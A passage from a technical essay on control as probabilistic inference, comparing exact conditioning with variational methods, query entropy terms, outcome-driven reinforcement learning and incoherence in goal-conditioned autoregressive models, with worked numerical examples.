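Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + λ log Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′)/λ).

One excellent next state can dominate this sum even if most of the others are terrible. Conditioning on success changes the agent's beliefs about its own actions, which is useful, but it also changes its beliefs about how the world will respond. In the example, the gamble pays off half the time, but the probability that it pays off given success at λ = 1 is 0.731.

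### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's remedy is a form of variational inference, which replaces a posterior with the closest distribution in some restricted family. Here, every distribution in the family has the real starting state and transition probabilities, and only the policy can vary. Jensen's inequality then gives a lower bound on the log-probability of success. Multiplied by λ, and leaving out a constant, the bound is

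expected total reward + λ × expected total entropy of the policy.

Entropy measures how random the policy is. It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action in a state, and log n if it chooses equally among n actions. The policy that maximises the bound follows from another backward pass:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

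The first line now uses the ordinary average over next states, so lucky outcomes count only in proportion to their probability. The second line is a "soft" maximum over actions, which is reasonable because the agent controls its actions. Rawlik and colleagues' better update has the same structure, but uses the previous policy in place of equal action priors.

The Q values are 0.6 for the sure reward and 0.5 for the gamble at every temperature λ. The variational policy takes the sure reward with probability 0.525 at λ = 1 and 0.622 at λ = 0.2, and this probability approaches 1 as λ falls to 0. Lowering the temperature therefore brings the variational policy closer to the best one, but makes exact conditioning more risk-seeking.

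The two backward passes can give very different values when rewards are discounted. Levine represents a discount factor γ by giving every action a probability of 1 − γ of moving to a final state with reward 0. Suppose that γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and the future is worth −10 if the episode continues. The discounted value is −9 under the variational pass and log(0.1 + 0.9 × exp(−10)), or about −2.3, under exact conditioning. If the future were worth −100, the values would be −90 and still about −2.3. An agent that conditions exactly plans as if the episode will end before the loss occurs, so it barely distinguishes a loss of 10 from a loss of 100.

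The variational method still doesn't maximise expected reward alone. Suppose one door leads to a room where one of ten actions gives 1 and the other nine give −100, and a second door leads to a room where all ten give 0. The highest reward comes from choosing the first door and then the good action. At λ = 1, however, the first room has a value of 1 and the second a value of log 10, or about 2.3, so the variational policy favours the second door. It favours the first only if λ is below about 0.43. Planning with the marginal query led to a similar mistake, where a state was avoided because a random later action would be fatal there, but with the variational method the designer can make the error as small as necessary by lowering λ.

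Levine also explained why the direction of the divergence matters. Suppose actions −1 and +1 earn high rewards and 0 earns a low one. Reward-weighted methods fit the policy to the good samples, so if the policy has to be a single bell curve, the best fit is centred on 0, the low-reward action. The variational method measures the divergence from the policy to the target, which favours a policy concentrated on one of the two good actions.

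### Is the variable fictitious?

*Distilling a Hierarchical Policy for Planning and Control* (2020) introduces Oₜ as an "artificial binary random variable", but Levine showed that the variable is optional. The model can attach the weight exp(r) directly to each state and action, as Ziebart did in 2010, without changing any later calculation. Levine called the choice between the two versions "simply a notational convenience". One advantage of omitting the variable is that the weights can exceed 1, so the rewards don't need to be shifted.

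None of this distinguishes the optimality variable from Cooper's V. Decision analysts could also remove V and work with the values directly. If an event only has to be something one can check, both variables qualify. After each step, an experimenter could toss a coin that lands heads with probability exp(R/λ), and count the episode as a success if every toss lands heads. At λ = 1, about 684 of a thousand gambles and 670 of a thousand sure rewards would succeed. Recording the tosses would show whether the model had forecast these numbers correctly.

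With linear rescaling, the success count measures the average reward. A count of 500 successes in a thousand gambles means an average of about 0.5, and any other linear scale gives the same average after conversion. With exponentiated rewards, the count converts to an equivalent payment that depends on λ. At λ = 1, 684 successes convert to 0.62. At λ = 5, the same gamble would produce about 909 successes, which convert to 0.525. Neither figure is the gamble's average reward. In the lottery interpretation of utility, each temperature corresponds to a particular taste for risk, which the designer chooses by setting λ.

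The choice of λ is easy to miss when the formula omits it. If a designer starts measuring rewards in pence instead of pounds, every reward becomes a hundred times larger, which is equivalent to dividing λ by 100. The same change of units makes no difference under Cooper's formula. Adding a constant to every reward in an episode of fixed length multiplies all the exponentiated weights by the same factor, so the posterior stays the same. Under linear rescaling, adding a constant can bring the posteriors closer together or move them further apart.

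The name "optimality" is also misleading. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020) explains that Oₜ = 1 implies the step was optimal. But the probability of Oₜ = 1 depends on how the reward compares with the largest reward anywhere in the problem, not with the rewards available in the agent's current state. If the agent can only choose between rewards of −3 and −5, then with λ = 1 the better choice is "optimal" with probability only 0.05.

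In one kind of problem, the exponentiated variable represents a real event. Suppose a rover crosses dangerous ground, and the designer sets the reward for each step to the logarithm of the chance of surviving it. With λ = 1, exp(reward) is then the chance of surviving the step, the product over the steps is the chance of surviving the whole trip, and "every variable equals 1" means that the rover arrived. Suppose, using the numbers from the gamble at λ = 1, that one route always gives a 0.670 chance of survival, and another gives a chance of either 1 or 0.368 with equal probability. The rover should take the second route, because its overall chance of survival is 0.684. Exact conditioning chooses that route, but maximising the expected sum of the rewards would choose the first. For rewards such as money or energy, success has no such meaning, and the planner's preference for risk comes only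 from the formula.

### What the exponential form made easier

With exponentiated rewards, one network can include a reward at every step and still multiply its probabilities in the usual way, without a random final time. Kappen and colleagues compared their method with Toussaint and Storkey's, which accepts any reward that depends on the state and action. Kappen's method requires the penalty on control to be a divergence, but it finds the optimal control in a single backward pass. Toussaint and Storkey's method has to alternate between evaluating a policy and improving it, and if rewards change over time, it also needs a separate computation for each episode length.

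The form also let planners use approximate inference algorithms for problems too large to solve exactly. Kappen and colleagues planned how to stack blocks by moving one at a time to a neighbouring position. For four blocks, six positions and eleven time steps, an exact algorithm needed about 15 gigabytes of memory. An approximate one handled 40 blocks, eight positions and 80 steps with about 27 megabytes, although it needed roughly an hour for each step. The resulting plan appeared accurate, but the problem was too large to check it against an exact solution.

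In reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and error, soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic maximise the same combination of reward and entropy. Both algorithms predate Levine's tutorial, which showed how they fit the variational model. They train neural networks to estimate the Q values or the policy, adding only the entropy term to the usual objective. Levine credited them with more stable learning and better exploration. In one experiment he described, a simulated four-legged robot earned rewards for speed in any direction. Ordinary reinforcement learning would settle on one arbitrary direction, while the policy that maximises reward plus entropy runs in all directions with equal probability. Researchers can then train this policy further for a task that requires a particular direction.

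The same model can also infer rewards from behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes finding a policy from known rewards and recovering unknown rewards from observed choices as two queries on one network. Randomness in the policy helps with the second query because people do not always choose the best option. A model of a perfect planner would give their mistakes a probability of zero, but a model that gives slightly worse actions a slightly lower probability can learn from those mistakes.

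## Conditioning on observed outcomes after 2006

After exponentiated rewards came into use, some researchers kept conditioning on events in the modelled world. In robotics the event is often easy to state, such as a hand reaching its target.

### A reached target and a low risk of collision

In *Probabilistic inference for structured planning in robotics* (2007), Toussaint and Goerick planned reaching movements for a humanoid upper body with 13 joints. Their network has one chain of variables for the joint angles and another for the position of the right hand. The joint angles determine where the hand is, but many postures put it in the same place.

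The network represents the target as a narrow bell curve around the desired final hand position. Other bell curves make small joint movements more probable than large ones and keep the joints near the middle of their range. The program first works along the chain of hand positions, which gives a straight line from start to target. It then finds postures that could follow this line, smooths the joint movements forwards and backwards in time, and uses the result to correct the hand's path. Two rounds were enough. The backward pass lets the target influence early postures, which a controller that works forwards one step at a time cannot do.

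The planned movement had a joint-movement penalty of 8.14, against 11.19 for a standard controller. Part of this reduction comes from letting the planner's hand follow a curve, which took less effort, while the standard controller had to follow a straight line. The comparison covers only one movement.

For a second experiment, Toussaint and Goerick added a table and a variable for the risk of hitting it at each step. The risk is 0 if the hand stays clearly above or below the table's height. If the hand crosses that height, the risk depends on how far it is from the table's edge. A bell curve centred on 0 makes high risks improbable. If its width of 0.1 is a standard deviation, a risk of 0.1 multiplies a movement's weight by 0.61 and a risk of 0.3 multiplies it by 0.01. The hand went around the edge when the target was just above the table, and moved almost straight to the target when it was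 just below. Toussaint and Goerick gave no numerical comparison with a controller that simply follows the pull of the target, because they expected it to get stuck under the table when the target was above.

An observer could check whether the hand reached the target and whether it hit the table, but the risk variable is a score that the designers chose. A low score makes a collision unlikely but not impossible. Toussaint and Goerick also suggested computing the probability of success or collision and using it to choose between actions at a higher level. This probability would reveal when every plan is bad, which a posterior over plans does not. They called such probabilities exact, but in this network they would be approximate because the program replaces the true distributions with bell curves.

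### Deriving a reward from an outcome

Toussaint and Goerick fixed the number of steps and wrote every preference into the network by hand. *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference* (2021) starts from a desired state g and derives a reward from it.

In the simplest version the arrival time is known. The evidence is that the state after the last of N actions is g. As in Levine's variational method, the transition probabilities stay as they are and only the policy can change. The objective is then

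E[log P(g | s_N, a_N)] − Σₜ E[KL(policy, action prior)],

where s_N and a_N are the last state and action before arrival. The first term acts as a reward, equal to the log-probability that the last action leads to g. The second penalises the policy for departing from the action prior.

This reward is useful when positions are continuous. If the learner got a reward of 1 only for reaching exactly g, it would almost never get one and would have little to learn from. The 2021 method learns a model that predicts a distribution over the next state, and the log-density at g falls gradually as the predicted position gets farther from g. If the distribution is Laplace with a scale of 1 cm, the reward for a move expected to end 3 cm from g is 2 lower than for one expected to end 1 cm away, so the learner can rank moves that both miss g.

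The full version treats the arrival time as unknown. Like Toussaint and Storkey's model, it has a prior over the final step, but it also learns how probable it is that the outcome arrives on the next step, given that it has not arrived yet. Let h₀ be the prior value of this probability, L the average log-probability that the next move produces g, and V′ the value of continuing. The best choice is

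h = h₀ exp(L) / [h₀ exp(L) + (1 − h₀) exp(V′)].

With h₀ = 0.1 and V′ = −3, h is about 0.64 if the next move has a 0.8 probability of reaching the goal, and about 0.002 if that probability is 0.001. The objective gives weight h to the immediate reward and 1 − h to the future, so the learner concentrates more on the immediate reward when the next move is likely to reach the goal. Keeping h fixed at h₀ gives an ordinary discounted problem with a discount factor of 1 − h₀.

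The paper's algorithm alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving both the policy and h. The main theorem is that, under the stated conditions, the algorithm converges to the best policy for this objective. The practical version trains neural networks and can reuse data collected by earlier policies. According to the paper, it learned significantly faster than alternative methods on a range of robot manipulation and locomotion tasks, without hand-designed rewards. Unlike Attias's method, it needs no fixed deadline and produces a policy that responds to the current state.

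However, the objective is only a lower bound on the log-probability of the outcome, and the policy that maximises the bound may not be the one most likely to succeed. Suppose one route always leads to a place from which the last move reaches the goal with probability 0.4. Another leads with equal probability to a place where that chance is 0.9 or to one where it is 0.1. The second route succeeds more often, with probability 0.5, but its expected log-probability is lower (−1.20, against −0.92 for the first), so the variational method selects the first.

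When success is a real event, holding the dynamics fixed introduces an unwanted preference for safety, although it removed an unwanted preference for risk when the rewards were amounts of money. In a model with finitely many states, any policy that might reach the last step with no chance of success has an expected log-probability of minus infinity. The learned Laplace model avoids this because its density is never zero.

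The event is observable in principle if the record includes the final time. But when positions are continuous, the probability of landing exactly on g is usually zero, so the model uses a density instead. A tester would have to choose a tolerance, such as 1 cm, before counting successes.

A goal can also be a whole distribution over final states. For example, a delivery robot might have to leave 60% of its parcels at one door and 40% at another. Success can be judged only over many deliveries, so the goal describes a policy rather than an event within an episode. A program can plan for such a goal by minimising the divergence between the predicted and desired distributions. This task differs from finding the right door under uncertainty. If each parcel belongs at the first door with probability 0.6 and otherwise at the second, always going to the first door succeeds 60% of the time, while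 choosing the doors at random in 60/40 proportion succeeds only 52% of the time.

### Different queries as different entropy terms

A planner that conditions on an observable event must still choose which query to use. Verma and Rao had compared the queries by example, and Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku put them into a single formula that shows what each one leaves out.

Let f be the weight of a complete story of states and actions. For a task with only a goal, f is the probability of the story's outcomes given its actions if the story ends at the goal, and 0 otherwise. Let q be any probability distribution over stories. Each query then looks for the q that maximises

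E[log f] + an entropy term,

where the average is over q. Only the entropy term differs:

| Query | Entropy term |
|---|---|
| Marginal | Entropy of the whole story |
| MAP action sequence | Entropy of the whole story, minus the entropy of each action considered separately |
| MPE | 0 |
| Best policy | Entropy of the starting state and of each outcome, given the state and action before it |

The marginal query in the table has no action prior. If all actions have equal prior probability, one also subtracts the logarithm of the number of actions at each step.

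The ferry, which lands on either bank with equal probability, illustrates the formula. The best policy is to go right from the left bank and left from the right bank, which gives two successful stories. Each has f = 0.5, so the first term is log 0.5. Adding the landing's entropy, log 2, gives 0, which is the logarithm of the policy's true chance of success, 1.

The MAP query also counts the entropy of the landing, but then subtracts the entropy of the second action, which is log 2 because the robot goes right or left equally often. The total is log 0.5, the value of a fixed sequence. The query in effect penalises the robot for reacting to where it is, and the penalty equals the mutual information between state and action, which measures how much the action depends on the state.

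The MPE query leaves out all the entropy. For the lift that stops at one of ten floors, each successful story has f = 0.09, so the query returns log 0.09. Adding the entropy in the choice of floor, log 10, would give the correct value, log 0.9.

The entropy terms also determine the order of the values. The MPE and equal-prior marginal values are never higher than the MAP value, which is never higher than the best policy's value. The marginal value without a prior is never lower than the best policy's value, and it can exceed 1, so it is not always a probability. In Verma and Rao's counterexample, it is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 for the inferior first action.

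This order does not guarantee that a query with a tighter bound on the value will lead to a better choice of action. Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku inferred from the order that planning with the MAP query, which has the tightest bound, should generally be no worse than planning with the other common queries. But suppose the alternative to the ferry is a tunnel that is open with probability 0.6 and has only one correct exit. Under the MAP query, the tunnel scores 0.6 and the ferry 0.5, so the planner picks the tunnel. Under the equal-prior marginal query, the tunnel scores 0.3 and the ferry 0.5, so the planner picks the ferry, which is the right choice.

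With rewards instead of a single goal, the formula uses exponentiated rewards, so even the best-policy version favors risk at any finite temperature. The paper also describes Toussaint and Storkey's method as exact but closer to learning than to inference, because it changes the network's parameters instead of querying a fixed network.

### Testing the planning query

For an ordinary MDP, the best-policy version requires one backward and one forward pass and amounts to value iteration. The formula is more useful when states have many parts. Thirty on-off switches, for example, have more than a billion joint states, too many to list in a table. Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku's algorithm, value belief propagation, instead passes messages between the parts that affect one another. The messages may not converge, and the answer is approximate even if they do.

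The 5,000 random test problems had only four time steps, so they were small enough to solve every query exactly. The chosen actions differed little in quality. The chart of these losses covers a range of about 0.02, on problems with a reward of 1.

The adjustable-surroundings problem was designed to make the differences large. An agent moves among six locations, one of which is the goal, and receives a reward only at the last of seven time steps. A dial controls the dynamics. At the dial's highest setting, the agent can jump to any location, but the correct jump depends on where it is. At the lowest setting, any jump reaches the goal. The reward at the goal is 1 with the dial at its highest setting and 0.33 otherwise, and each turn of the dial moves the agent to a random location other than the goal.

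The planning algorithm got the full reward by waiting until the last step to jump, while the program that approximates the MAP query spent five actions turning the dial down. Turning it down would have been sensible for an agent that could not observe its surroundings, because waiting and then making a jump fixed in advance would reach the goal only one time in five. A perfect MPE planner would earn about 0.13 on average.

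Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku also tested the new algorithm on six sets of problems from a 2011 planning competition, each with ten problems of 40 steps. They measured randomness on a scale from 0 to 1. Four sets scored below 0.05, and on these the algorithm was competitive with the best existing methods. On the two more random sets, at 0.18 and 0.23, it clearly outperformed SOGBOFA-LC, a MAP-based planner that came second in the 2018 competition. None of the sets was as random as the synthetic problems on which the new algorithm did best.

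The comparison measured rewards but not speed, and the new algorithm could use up to 150,000 rounds of messages for each decision. It also ran at a finite temperature, because the version for ordinary expected reward often failed to converge. Every method planned either four or nine steps ahead, and the researchers reported whichever gave the better result on each problem.

### Conditioning on success at every step

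A program can also condition on success again at each step. It first learns to predict actions from past behaviour, then generates each action given the current state and eventual success. It generates each action as if later ones will follow the past behaviour, but it will condition those on success too. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) studies this mismatch, which it calls incoherence. An autoregressive model generates its actions one at a time, each depending on what came before.

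In their example, a runner chooses between a ridge and a forest, and each trail then forks. On the ridge, one branch always leads to success and the other ends in a chasm. In the forest, both branches succeed with probability 3/4. If past runners chose at random, the ridge led to success half the time, so a runner who conditions on success chooses the ridge with probability 0.4 and the forest with probability 0.6. But a runner who conditions on success again at the ridge's fork never takes the branch to the chasm, and so always succeeds there.

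The marginal query in Verma and Rao's counterexample makes the same mistake for a different reason. Here the program's model of past runners is already perfect, but it also needs a prediction of its own later choices. Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku had noted that marginal inference chooses well if the result of every action is certain and success is all-or-nothing. The mountain race meets the first condition but not the second, because the forest gives only a 3/4 chance of success.

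A common remedy is to let the program act, retrain it on its own behaviour and condition on success again. This repeats the exact EM update, with each posterior becoming the next prior. For the mountain race it gives:

| Rounds of conditioning | Probability of choosing the ridge | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
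| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The first round makes choosing the ridge less likely but raises the overall chance of success, because it removes the branch to the chasm. Each later round multiplies the odds of choosing the ridge by 4/3.

Karwowski and Douglas state that retraining never lowers the expected sum of rewards, and that it reaches the best policy if every action starts with a positive probability. Their rewards are the logarithms of success probabilities, so both claims hold when each action has only one possible result. When outcomes are random, the claims apply to the probability of success instead. In the earlier choice between a sure 0.6 and a gamble, repeated conditioning at λ = 1 makes the gamble more probable. Starting from equal probabilities, this raises the probability of success from 0.677 to 0.684 but lowers the expected reward from 0.55 to 0.50.

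Karwowski and Douglas measure incoherence by comparing the policy with a reference that chooses each action in proportion to exp(Q/δ). Here Q is the logarithm of the policy's own chance of success after that action, and a smaller δ makes the reference prefer better actions more strongly. With δ = 1, the reference chooses the ridge with probability 0.57. The policy's KL divergence from this reference rises from 0.06 after one round to 0.26 after ten, because the retrained policy comes to prefer the ridge more strongly than the reference does. With δ = 0.1, the divergence after ten rounds is only 0.02. Their result that incoherence disappears likewise depends on δ shrinking as the number of rounds grows.

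They also proved that when actions have deterministic outcomes, k rounds of retraining have the same effect as conditioning once with all rewards multiplied by k. In the notation for exponentiated rewards, this divides the temperature by k. When outcomes are random, the two procedures can differ, although in the paper's example they give one action nearly equal probabilities, 25/61 and 7/17.

Incoherence is separate from the problem of luck, where a program imitates reckless behaviour that happened to succeed in the recorded data. The mountain race has no luck in its moves, and retraining can correct the program's predictions about itself without making the world more predictable. Karwowski and Douglas tested their results only on toy problems. They suggested training a model on chess games, where one could compute exactly how much incoherence affects it.

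In best-of-k sampling, a language model produces k answers and a scoring program picks the best, which requires extra computation for every question. Retraining the model on its own outputs does much of that computation once, during training. Suppose the task is a mathematics problem and a program checks the final answer. The success event is then "the checker accepted the answer", which anyone can observe, although a faulty checker may accept a wrong one.

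The words the model has written do not change by chance, and the checker either accepts or rejects the answer. Conditioning exactly on acceptance at every word would therefore always produce an accepted answer without retraining, as long as the model could produce one at all. This is hard to compute because it requires knowing which unfinished answers can still lead to acceptance. In practice, the model has to learn this from samples. If it solves a problem 20% of the time, four independent attempts include at least one accepted answer with probability 0.59.
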